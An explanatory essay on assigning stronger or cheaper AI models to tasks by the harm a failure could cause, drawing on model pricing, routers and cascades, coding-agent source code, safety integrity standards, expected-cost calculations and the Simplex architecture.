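# Assigning AI models by task criticality, with lessons from mixed-criticality engineering

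## The practice and the assumptions behind it

Organisations that use several AI models often assign the strongest model to tasks where a failure would do serious damage, and cheaper models to the rest. This divides the work by what safety engineers call criticality, which is how much assurance against failure a function needs, given the harm its failure could do.

A software company might run AI agents on its own code. One agent writes commit messages, the short notes that record what each change did. A second summarizes the day's server logs for the engineers on duty, and a third edits the system that charges customers' cards. The company can buy two models, one far more expensive than the other. A clumsy commit message confuses someone for a minute, but a wrong line in the payment code can charge thousands of people twice. The company would naturally use the expensive model for the payment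 system and the cheap one for the messages and logs.

### Model tiers and their prices

AI companies sell language models in tiers that differ in price and in how hard a task the models can do. Anthropic has four main tiers, in order of increasing price and capability: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Customers pay by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the lowest price, $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. The highest, listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is $8 and $40, or 80 times as much. The gap has widened quickly. The models that these two replaced, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1, cost $1 and $10 per million input tokens, a ratio of ten. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku 5.5 on shorter prompts, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing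 Claude Haiku 5.5*.

Summarizing one of the company's logs, with 50,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, costs about half a cent on Haiku 5.5 and 44 cents on Fable 5.2. A thousand summaries a day would cost $5.50 on Haiku and $440 on Fable.

The price per token can mislead on harder work. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* advises customers to begin with the most intelligent model generally available, partly because a more capable model often gets a task right in fewer turns and so may cost less per task. It also says that customers who begin with a small model will find it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the setup around it. The price per token is a better guide for log summaries, where the input makes up most of the bill whichever model runs.

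### Agents, routers and cascades

An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model's output names an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. A subagent is another agent that the main agent starts to do part of the job. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. When a subagent finishes, it returns only a summary of its work to the main conversation.

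Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, divides work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the main agent should focus on requirements, decisions and final outputs while subagents explore the code, run tests or go through logs. The first reason both companies give is to keep search results and error logs from cluttering the main conversation. Neither presents the practice mainly as a way to save money, and Anthropic lists lower cost last among five benefits.

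A person or a program has to choose a model for each task. The simplest method is fixed assignment, in which a person specifies in advance, in code or in a settings file, which model handles each kind of task. For example, commit messages might always go to the cheap model. A router examines each task as it arrives and picks one model before any model has tried it. In a cascade, a weaker model tries first, and the system calls a stronger one if the first answer looks doubtful.

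Routers and cascades use different information, as Moslem and Kelleher (2026) explain in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. A router that acts before any model answers has the text of the request and perhaps facts about the available models, such as price or specialism. A cascade also has the weaker model's answer and any signals that come with it: the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or the verdict of a separate checker. Both can make the choice with a simple threshold or a classifier trained on past results.

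Suppose an engineer at the company types "fix the rounding in the invoice export". A router has to choose a model based on those seven words. A cascade would have the cheap model draft the fix and would then assess the draft. Moslem and Kelleher note that working systems often combine routing and cascading.

Anthropic also promotes what it calls the advisor strategy, which fits neither definition. A cheaper model does the work throughout and calls a stronger one to check its plan or evaluate a result. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, at 63% of the price.

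*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2,289 studies, including 672 on choosing a model for a query and 314 on delegating subtasks to agents. It treats all of these as one kind of decision, in which a system inspects an input and then allocates resources to it. The review excludes static pipelines, where nothing inspects the input, so it does not cover fixed assignment, which is common in the programs people actually run.

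### How coding agents assign models

The best evidence on current practice comes from source code. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined 13 open-source coding agents and recorded which models each one calls and for what. Two of them, Agentless and mini-swe-agent, use a single model throughout. OpenHands can route between models but uses one by default, and its only working router uses only the input's length and whether it contains images. The other ten use more than one model.

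Rombaut sees cost as the main reason developers send mechanical jobs to cheaper models and keep expensive ones for reasoning. Aider has a "weak model" setting for the model that writes commit messages and summarises long conversations. OpenCode lets users choose a model for each type of subagent. Prometheus divides the work more finely, and its developers wrote the division into the code. Its advanced model analyses the problem, edits the code and uses ten votes to choose between candidate patches. Its base model searches the graph that represents the code base and handles the test runs.

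Gemini CLI, Google's agent, comes closest to a full router. It applies seven rules to each request in order and uses the first decision it gets, so easy cases never reach the more elaborate classifiers. One of those classifiers can be a small model on the user's own machine, which avoids paying for a call just to choose a model.

Several of the ten use a second model for other reasons. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can switch models when an attempt fails, in case a different one succeeds. Cline lets the user set one model for planning and another for acting. Moatless Tools can use a separate model to score the steps the first proposes.

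Rombaut found only one case among the 13 of a second model used for safety instead of cost or capability. Codex CLI has a component named Guardian, a separate model that assesses the risk of an action before the agent takes it. Guardian does this whatever the task is, and does not sort tasks by their consequences.

Thirteen agents are a small sample, and Rombaut did not choose them at random. The study also had to leave out products whose code is not public, including Claude Code. Source code is good evidence of what a program does by default but weaker evidence of why, so the finding about motive is an interpretation, though it is easy to accept for Aider, OpenCode and Prometheus.

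Claude Code's documentation fills part of the gap. Anthropic suggests sending tasks to Haiku to control costs, but it chose a more cautious default, in which a user-defined subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that started it. A company that keeps this default therefore uses the same model for the log search and the payment code. An earlier version of the documentation listed Sonnet as the default for any subagent without a model setting.

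Explore, the built-in subagent for searching code, is a partial exception. If the main conversation runs on Fable, Explore drops one tier to Opus for customers who connect to Anthropic directly, but stays on Fable for those who use most cloud providers. A subagent also passes its model on to any subagents it starts. If a user sets a reviewing subagent to Haiku, the subagents it starts run on Haiku too, unless someone has set them otherwise.

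Claude Code also has a built-in fixed assignment, called "opusplan" in Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Opus makes the plan, and Sonnet, the cheaper of the two models, then writes the code to carry it out.

OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the software. Unless the user names a model, Codex can pick a setup that balances intelligence, speed and price. In guidance from before the GPT-6 models, OpenAI gave the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as a likely choice for quick scans and GPT-5.5 for more demanding reasoning. It also recommended a high setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through before it answers, for agents that trace complex logic or check assumptions, such as reviewers and security agents. This recommendation is the closest in the guidance to sorting tasks by consequence, but the reason given is the complexity of the work.

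Most of the published advice sorts tasks by difficulty. Anthropic's guide to its models lists four questions for customers: how hard the task is, how fast the answer must come, which models the organisation can use, and how the volume of work affects the bill. None of them covers the consequences of a failure. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, recommends a larger model for subtle bugs, unfamiliar domains and decisions about architecture, and a smaller one for mechanical changes and edits that the user can describe precisely. A user following that advice would give a one-line change to the payment system to the smaller model.

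Some users argue for sorting tasks by consequence. *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, asks for separate model settings for each worker that Codex starts, because workers on a high reasoning setting quickly use up a shared allowance on chores such as looking up documentation. The post argues, "The critical path may need deep reasoning; every side task usually does not."

### A precedent in engineering

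Engineers who build vehicles and aircraft have long dealt with a similar problem. A drone's flight control and camera software may run on one processor, though only a flight control failure can crash the drone. Giving each function its own computer keeps camera faults from affecting flight control, but it adds weight and cost and leaves much of the hardware idle. Sharing one processor avoids this waste, but the camera software may then take processor time or overwrite memory that flight control needs.

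Mixed-criticality engineering is the attempt to keep functions separate enough for engineers to vouch for the critical ones, while sharing enough hardware to use it well. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2026) reviews the research published since a 2007 paper by Steve Vestal. The final edition covers scheduling on one processor and on several, shared resources and industrial practice. Safety standards grade criticality in integrity levels, which the next section explains.

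The software company is in a similar position. Its agents share one budget and one code base, and they often read text that other agents wrote. Calls to the expensive model are the scarce resource, and separation becomes an issue wherever the agent that edits the payment system reads a cheap model's output.

### Four premises

The argument for the practice is that if the company knows which tasks are dangerous to get wrong, and the expensive model gets them wrong less often, then money spent on that model prevents more harm in the payment system than in the logs. Stated in full, the argument has four premises, and each can be false independently of the others.

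1. *A task's consequences can be known before anyone assigns it.* A person or a program has to mark the payment change as critical and the log summary as harmless while the work is still undone, from a description that may be one line long. The next section, *Criticality, difficulty and the price of a mistake*, examines what such a mark ought to measure. *When a task is given the wrong criticality level* deals with errors in the marking.

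2. *The stronger model fails less where failure is costly.* Buyers rank models by their average success on tests, whereas the company wants fewer failures of one particular kind, such as a double charge. *Whether a more capable model is a more dependable one* compares the two. *Using several weaker models for one critical task* considers whether the company needs the stronger model for this at all, or could have cheap ones check each other.

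3. *A weaker model's failure stays within its own task.* Suppose the cheap model leaves a warning about failed refunds out of its log summary. If nobody relies on the summary, the harm ends there. It spreads if the agent on the payment system takes the summary as its picture of what is going wrong. *How a weaker model's failure reaches critical work* follows the routes by which this happens, and *Which steps in a chain of models need the strongest one* asks where along such a chain the company should put its best model.

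4. *The saving exceeds the losses that sorting adds.* A router costs something to run, a cascade pays for first attempts that it then throws away, and both sometimes send a task to the wrong model. Even fixed assignment needs somebody to keep the list up to date as the code and the models change. *How mixed-criticality scheduling shares scarce resources* looks at how engineers divide limited capacity without starving the critical functions, and *What routers and cascades sort by, and how well* sets the measured savings of these systems against their mistakes.

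## Criticality, difficulty and the price of a mistake

As the first premise requires, safety engineers routinely grade the functions of an aircraft, car or railway by the harm a failure could cause, before anyone writes the software. A company labelling its AI tasks can learn from them what the label should measure and why a task's difficulty or importance is a poor guide to it.

### How engineers assign a level

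Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing the ways the whole system could hurt someone and tracing each one back to the functions that could cause it. Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, describe a common next step, failure modes, effects and criticality analysis. For each function, engineers write down how it could do the wrong thing, act late or not act at all. They work out each failure's causes, its effect on the system and how severe that effect would be. Then they look for protections in the design that would limit the damage, such as a backup. The criticality level they assign depends on the most severe failure and on how well these protections work.

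The software company could treat card charging the same way. The function can charge the wrong amount, charge twice or fail to charge. A double charge could leave customers overdrawn. If a nightly check compares charges with orders and refunds the duplicates, most of the harm lasts less than a day, and the company could justify a lower criticality level than it could without the check.

Industries use different factors to decide how critical a system is. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the severity of the possible failure determines the development assurance level (DAL). Level A covers software whose failure could kill many people or destroy the aircraft. A level B failure could seriously or fatally injure a few of the people on board. A level C failure makes the aircraft less capable, or the crew less able to cope with bad conditions. Level D failures reduce safety only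 slightly, and level E failures do not affect it.

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which rates a potential failure on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Failures that fall below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary quality control. When each rating is at least 1, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

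None of these ratings measures how often the component fails, so engineers can set the level before they know how reliable it will be, and then develop the component to meet that level.

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the method to a generic system that keeps a car in its lane by steering. They identified five hazards, rated each across 48 driving scenarios and kept its worst rating. One hazard was that the system would steer too little and let the car drift out of its lane. At over 100 km/h on a divided highway, with a distracted driver, the car could hit a roadside obstacle. They rated this hazard ASIL D because such a crash could kill (S3), cars spend much of their time on such roads (E4), and a distracted driver could hardly prevent it (C3). For a car whose driver stays attentive, they rated the same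 hazard only ASIL B.

Similarly, if the software company's engineers stop reading each change the agent makes to the payment system, the agent's work becomes more critical, even though the agent is doing exactly what it did before. Lohn (2020) makes the same point about cars in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, predicting that some systems will move to higher levels as automation leaves drivers less able to step in.

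ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, which grades functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4. Each level has a tolerable rate of dangerous failure. For railways, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives this rate as less than one in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and less than one in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years, at SIL 4. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4 and train door control is SIL 3.

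| Standard | Used for | Levels, lowest to highest | Basis for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | SIL 1 to 4 | Risk; each project defines its own severity categories |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | DAL E to A | Severity of the failure |

A program's level determines how rigorously developers must build, test and review it. Lohn sets approximate failure rates for several industries side by side to give AI developers a sense of scale, but warns that this does the standards a disservice. Esper and colleagues go further on software, arguing that developing a program to a given level does not give it a failure rate, because the industry has no trusted method of predicting how often software will fail.

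### Why a level belongs to a whole function

In these standards, a function is something the whole system does, such as braking. Braking depends on sensors, software and the parts that press the brake pads, and a fault in any of them can leave the car unable to stop, so engineers assign the level to braking as a whole. Esper and colleagues quote a note in IEC 61508 that software "has no SIL in its own right". When engineers speak of "SIL 3 software", they mean software that they have good reason to trust in a SIL 3 function if they follow its manual.

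The parts then inherit the level. Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, explain that a chip or program that serves several functions takes the highest level among them. Engineers can give a part a lower level if it could not cause the dangerous failure by itself. The paper's example is an electric motor that must not start at the wrong moment, a requirement at ASIL D. This type of motor turns only when it receives precisely timed signals on three wires, and a broken driver circuit could not produce them by accident. The engineers could therefore lower the circuit and the motor to QM. If the motor had not needed such precise signals, they would have had to leave both at D.

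For the software company, the function is something like "customers pay the right amount, once". The agent that edits the payment code serves it. The cheap agent that summarizes server logs may serve it too, if the engineers on duty rely on its summaries to notice failed refunds. The criticality of "summarizing logs" therefore depends on who will use the summary and for what. Fixed assignment usually chooses a model by the kind of job, so it grades each job separately and can easily miss the job's role in the function. *How a weaker model's failure reaches critical work* examines the consequences.

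Nor does a model have a criticality level. The same model might write commit messages in the morning and refund instructions in the afternoon.

### Criticality is neither difficulty nor importance

Most published advice on choosing a model sorts tasks by difficulty, and so do most routers, as *What routers and cascades sort by, and how well* explains. But a task's difficulty is separate from the harm a mistake would cause.

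| | Little harm if wrong | Grave harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Writing a commit message | Copying a drug dose from a prescription into a patient's record |
| **Hard** | Solving an olympiad problem for the staff newsletter | Finding out why two payment requests sent at the same moment sometimes charge a card twice |

Sorting by difficulty and sorting by criticality lead to the same choice of model for the commit message and the payment bug, but to different choices for the dose and the newsletter. Almost any current model can copy a dose, so a company that sorts by difficulty would give that job to its cheapest one, even though a misplaced decimal point could give the patient ten times the right amount. The same company would use its best model for the newsletter.

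A task's criticality level determines only how rigorously developers must work on it. Esper and colleagues object to a habit among researchers of treating tasks with higher levels as more important. They compare two failures in a car that are equally severe (S3) and equally hard to control (C3). The first gets ASIL A because the situation that makes it dangerous almost never arises, while the second gets ASIL D because its situation arises all the time. Either failure could kill someone, so it makes little sense to call one of the functions less important.

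The argument is weaker for aircraft. DO-178C bases the level on severity, so a failure at level A is worse than one at level C. But even there, the level does not rank functions by how much people need them. The same is true at the software company, where product recommendations may bring in a third of revenue, yet a bad recommendation hurts nobody. Giving the best model to the most important product may be a good business decision, but it does not manage the risk of harm.

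### The expected cost of a mistake

The best case for matching models to criticality is a short calculation. Suppose the company's weak model costs $0.01 a task and fails on 10% of tasks, while its strong model costs $0.50 and fails on 2%. The price of error is the amount the company would pay to avoid a single mistake on the task. The expected cost of a task is then the cost of running the model plus the failure rate times the price of error:

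- weak model: $0.01 + 0.10 × price of error
- strong model: $0.50 + 0.02 × price of error

The two models cost the same overall when an error costs (0.50 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.02), or about $6.13. Above that, the strong model is cheaper.

| Price of error | Weak model, expected cost per task | Strong model, expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.11 | $0.52 |
| $6.13 | $0.62 | $0.62 |
| $100 | $10.01 | $2.50 |
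| $1,000 | $100.01 | $20.50 |

A reasonable estimate for the cost of a confusing commit message is $1, while a wrong line in the payment code might cost $1,000 on average. Suppose the company has 1,000 tasks a day, of which 50 are payment work and 950 are as low-stakes as commit messages. Including the expected cost of mistakes, the daily total would be about $5,105 if the weak model did everything and $1,519 if the strong model did. It would be about $1,130 if the strong model did the payment work and the weak model did the rest.

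Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the weak model away from the payment work, which the company could do without sorting tasks. Sorting saves a further $390 a day, but sending five payment tasks to the weak model by mistake would cancel that saving. *When a task is given the wrong criticality level* discusses this risk.

The company only needs to know whether a task's price of error is above or below $6.13, which is obvious for most tasks. When the price is close to that threshold, choosing the wrong model costs little. At a price of error of $10, for example, it costs about 31 cents.

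The break-even price also depends on how hard the task is for each model, because it is the gap in running cost divided by the gap in failure rate. Suppose the weak model miscopies one drug dose in 10,000 and the strong model one in 20,000. The strong model would then pay for itself only if a wrong dose cost more than $9,800. A serious overdose can easily cost more than that, so the strong model may still be worth buying. But when both models are nearly perfect, the hospital would probably gain more from a simple program that compares the copied dose with the original.

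### Zellinger and Thomson's test

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, developed this kind of calculation into a general method and tried it on real models. They give each answer a reward:

r = −(C + λ_L × L + λ_E × E + λ_A × A)

C is the cost of running the model in dollars, and L is the time it takes. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A is 1 if the system declines to answer, for example to pass the question to a person, and 0 otherwise. The three λs are the prices the organisation would pay to save a unit of time, to avoid an error, and to avoid getting no answer. The reward is never above zero, and the best system is the one with the highest average reward. If waiting costs nothing and the system always answers, the formula reduces to the calculation above.

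Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty. Three of them, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The other three were GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Zellinger and Thomson kept only problems with numerical answers and drew 500 at each of three difficulty levels. Llama 3.1 405B marked the answers against the official solutions.

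On the hardest problems, the reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports error rates of 2.8% for Qwen3, 3.8% for o3 and 5.8% for R1, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4.1, 24.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 30.6% for Llama 3.1 405B.

With no charge for waiting, the reasoning models became the better choice once an error cost more than a very small amount, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for that threshold. It is $0.01 in the abstract and conclusion, $0.20 in the results section, and, in Zellinger's charts, $0.20 for problems of medium difficulty and $0.14 for the hardest. The higher figures fit the other data better. The two groups' average error rates on the hardest problems differ by about 21 percentage points, so a threshold of $0.14 implies that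 a reasoning model's answer cost about three cents more. That is consistent with the one to ten cents that Zellinger and Thomson report as the cost of a query.

Either figure is tiny compared with the cost of human work. If a mistake only makes a worker spend five minutes redoing the task, it costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

Waiting time changes the result considerably, because reasoning models took up to ten times as long to answer. When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, they were generally the better choice only if a mistake cost more than about $10. At $10 a minute, or $600 an hour, that threshold rose to $100.

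Zellinger and Thomson also compared Qwen3 alone with cascades in which one of the non-reasoning models tried first. The smaller model checked its own answer and passed the question to Qwen3 if the estimated chance that the answer was right fell below a cut-off. They set the cut-off on 250 of the hardest problems and tested it on the other 250. When waiting was free, Qwen3 alone generally did better once the price of error passed $0.10. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 a minute, and to $1,000 at $10 a minute.

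One cascade was an exception. With Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, the cascade beat Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios, including at prices of error up to $10,000. That is surprising, since Llama 3.1 405B made the most mistakes of the six. Zellinger and Thomson attribute it to the model's skill at checking its own answers. They show that a cascade's error rate equals the rate from passing on the same share of questions at random, minus a term that measures how closely the questions passed on match the smaller model's mistakes. (A further term, for the larger model's mistakes, is usually small.)

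The company's two models show how much it matters which tasks are passed on. Suppose the weak model passes 300 of every 1,000 tasks to the strong model, at an average cost of 16 cents a task, and would fail on 100 of the 1,000 by itself. If the 300 are chosen at random, they include only 30 of those failures, and 76 wrong answers remain, six of them from the strong model. If the 300 include 80 of the failures, only 26 wrong answers remain. The random cascade is never the best choice, whatever a wrong answer costs. The better cascade beats the strong model alone as long as a wrong answer costs less than about $57.

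The $10,000 result is less reliable than it looks. Qwen3's error rate implies only about seven mistakes on 250 test problems. At $10,000 a mistake, one mistake more or fewer changes the average cost by $40 a question, far more than any model cost to run, so a handful of problems could decide which system comes out ahead. Llama 3.1 405B also marked the answers, which may have made its self-checks look more accurate. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge this but think the effect is limited, because the marking used the official solutions and the self-checks did not.

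Their main conclusion is that organisations automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, since mistakes are likely to cost far more than running it. This challenges the practice of sorting tasks by criticality, which is of little use if almost every task is above the threshold.

That seems right for much work, but it depends on the strong model's answers costing only cents more. Qwen3 was the cheapest of the six models per token, and it cost more per question than the non-reasoning models only because it wrote much more. The cost gap can be much wider on longer jobs. If a long coding task cost $1 on a weak model and $20 on a strong one, with the same failure rates of 10% and 2%, the break-even price of error would be $237.50.

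The recommendation also leaves out bulk work, such as going through large numbers of database records, where each mistake is minor. Zellinger and Thomson did not study such jobs. The company's log summaries are an example, and each costs about 43 cents more on Fable 5.2 than on Haiku 5.5. With an eight-percentage-point gap in failure rates, Fable would be worth the extra money only if a bad summary cost more than about $5.40. Haiku is the sensible choice for routine summaries that nobody relies on for anything serious.

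Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a different measure, the expected cost of getting one correct answer, and reach a conclusion more favourable to small models. They find lightweight models the most cost-effective for basic quantitative tasks, and reasoning models for complex ones. By this measure, the company's weak model costs about 1.1 cents per correct answer and its strong one 51 cents. The measure assumes that the user notices a wrong answer and that the only cost of the error is another attempt. That is reasonable for code that an automatic test will reject if it is wrong, but not for a drug dose. Zellinger and Thomson add that repeated attempts may keep failing, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

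### Where a dollar price breaks down

All of this depends on a sensible price of error. Zellinger and Thomson estimate one for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume an average payout of $500,000 and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a justified claim, which gives about $333 per error. Elsewhere they round this up to $1,000. The estimate covers what a mistake costs the hospital. It leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, who on these figures are almost all of those who suffer from a missed diagnosis.

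The price of error is defined as what the organisation using the model would pay for a mistake, so it leaves out losses that fall on others. A company whose customers bear the losses from its mistakes will therefore calculate a low price and choose a weak model, which will be the right choice by its own accounts. The engineering standards have less of this problem because severity in ISO 26262, for example, measures injury to people, regardless of who pays for it.

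Rare, very large losses are hard to price, even for a company that bears them all. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 mistakes in the payment code cost $5 to fix, and the other one exposes customers' card numbers and costs $5 million. The average cost of a mistake is about $5,005. But if the company reviews its last 200 mistakes, it has an 82% chance of finding only the $5 kind. In that case, it would set the price of error at $5, just below the break-even point, and give the payment code to the weak model.

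Zellinger and Thomson suggest treating an uncertain price as a range of possible values, each with a probability. This helps only if the company knows that the large loss is possible. And if the company has to choose a model before learning the true price, the formula uses only the average. A company with $2 million in the bank could absorb many $5 mistakes, but the single large one would bankrupt it, so it should be willing to pay more than the average to avoid that.

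Some harm cannot be undone. The company can refund a double charge, and the customer may end up no worse off, but no payment can bring back a patient who dies of an overdose. A hospital can still put a figure on such a death, as courts and insurers do, but that doesn't mean anyone would accept the money in exchange. Irreversible harm also makes it unsafe to learn by trial and error. A company can try a weak model on refund emails for a week and switch if it does badly, because those mistakes can be corrected. The ASIL table contains no prices, so a car maker cannot lower the level of a steering fault by showing that the extra work would be expensive.

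Comparing two models can also show which is better without showing whether it is reliable enough for the task. If an error costs $1 million, the strong model is clearly better, but its expected cost is still about $20,000 a task. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions that act only occasionally. Lohn puts the loosest level on that scale at one failure in ten uses and the next at one in a hundred, so a model that fails 2% of the time would meet only the loosest.

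At such prices, the company should consider using neither model alone, an option that the last term of Zellinger and Thomson's formula accounts for. If an engineer charges $100 to do the task and never makes a mistake, the company should prefer the engineer to the strong model once an error costs more than $4,975. If the engineer fails 1% of the time, that threshold rises to $9,950.

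## Whether a more capable model is a more dependable one

In the calculations above, the software company's strong model failed on 2% of tasks and its weak model on 10%. Such figures come from tests of average success, which measure capability. A safety engineer would ask for assurance, which is evidence that a component will not fail in the ways that matter. The practice's second premise is that capability and assurance rise together. They often do, but a stronger model can also fail in more damaging ways, and some safety-critical designs deliberately rely on the simpler of two components.

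### What a test score leaves out

Two very different models could both fail 2% of the tasks on a test. One might get every task that involves time zones wrong and everything else right. The company could spot the pattern and give those tasks to an engineer. The other might fail at random, on any task. If it handled 50 payment tasks a day, the company would have only a 36% chance of getting through a day without a failure.

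In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences in 14 models working as agents. They scored how consistent each model was from run to run, how robust it was to small changes in the task, how predictable its failures were and how much damage those failures could do. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study predates the current generation of models, so the gap between capability and reliability may have changed.

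*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents in power grids, vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks. It describes a reliable agent as one that behaves consistently under the conditions its designers intended and fails no more often than the job can tolerate. An agent could therefore be reliable enough to summarize logs but far too unreliable to switch a power line. The paper favors graded certification for agents, like the levels in aviation and car making.

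Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model fails on a share p of tasks, its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A perfect score on 500 tests therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.6%. To show that a model miscopies fewer than one drug dose in 10,000, a hospital would have to check about 30,000 copies and find no mistakes. The test prescriptions would also have to resemble the ones the model will copy in use.

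*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives comparable figures for control systems. A developer relying on a record of past use would need 3 million hours without failure (about 340 years) for SIL 1 and 300 million (about 34,000 years) for SIL 4. Many devices can accumulate these hours together, but a new version of a model would restart the count. Braband and Schäbe conclude that such records are hard to build in practice and that assessors will have to analyse the model itself.

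### Simplex: relying on the simpler part

Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, described a design in which safety depends on the less capable of two components. The design, called the Simplex architecture, would work like this on a drone:

1. Engineers build two flight controllers. One is complex and flies very well, but nobody can prove that it always behaves. The other is simple and flies adequately, and the engineers can verify it.
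2. They work out the recovery region, which is the set of positions, speeds and tilts from which the simple controller can always bring the drone back under control.
3. The complex controller flies the drone. Many times a second, a small program checks whether its next command could take the drone out of the recovery region.
4. If it could, the program blocks the command and hands control to the simple controller. The complex controller can take over again once the drone is well inside the region.

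For some controllers, engineers can find the recovery region mathematically. Let x be a list of numbers recording how far the drone is from steady flight. They look for a matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx always shrinks while the simple controller flies the drone. They then scale P so that every state with V(x) ≤ 1 lies within the drone's physical limits. A drone that starts in that set under the simple controller cannot leave it, because leaving would require V to grow.

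The safety argument depends on the simple controller, the switching program and the engineers' model of the drone, not on the complex controller, which could be a neural network that occasionally sends nonsense commands. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

Sha assumed that a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the effort its developers spend on it. The effort that makes a simple program very dependable may therefore do little for a complex one.

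A component is simple in Sha's sense only if people can examine it and establish what it will do. Nobody can do this with the cheap model, which is still a neural network, so giving it the payment code would bring the company more mistakes and no more assurance. A short conventional program that refuses any charge without a matching order would be a better equivalent of the simple controller. *Using several weaker models for one critical task* discusses such checkers.

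Simplex also requires that the simple component have a safe action to take. A drone can hover or land, and a program can hold back a suspicious charge. But if the agent got stuck writing the payment code, neither that program nor a verified controller could finish it.

### What safety standards allow AI to do

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lists AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022). The concern is that AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test, and can make it harder to show that the software meets its specification and has no built-in design faults. Developers can still use AI with a good enough justification, but Sovrano and Masetti think that in practice the label keeps it out of many critical systems.

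They found the same attitude in the standards for railway software, process plants and machinery, which derive from IEC 61508, and in those for nuclear plants and aircraft software. ISO 26262, the car standard, was the only exception they knew of, because it does not mention AI. ISO has since published a separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, read the IEC 61508 entry more narrowly. They take it to cover AI that corrects faults in a control system while the system is running, and a system that rearranges itself after a fault is hard to predict. They argue that a trained model built into the system from the start is different, because engineers can estimate how often it will make mistakes even if the individual mistakes are unpredictable. Assessors could then treat wrong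 answers like random hardware failures and allot them part of the dangerous-failure rate that the SIL allows.

That allowance is very small. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, most of whom work for the train maker Alstom, observe that accuracy targets for AI models are typically 80% to 99%, far below what any SIL requires. A detector that made one decision a second and was right 99% of the time would be wrong 36 times an hour, whereas even SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A good design could keep most of those mistakes from becoming dangerous, but to meet SIL 1 it would have to catch nearly all of them. Railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

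Newer guidance is more precise about what AI may do. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety. AI has the most influence when it makes decisions inside a safety function, less when engineers use it only to develop the function, and none when it is separated enough that it cannot affect safety. The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, the second needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for the third.

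TR 5469 also accepts that some established checks do not work on trained models. Code coverage, for example, measures how much of a program the tests have run, which reveals little when a model's behaviour comes from its training data. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that the report recommends protective designs and monitoring during operation instead. They describe TR 5469 as an interim guide until the completion of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a more detailed specification that was still under development when they wrote in 2026.

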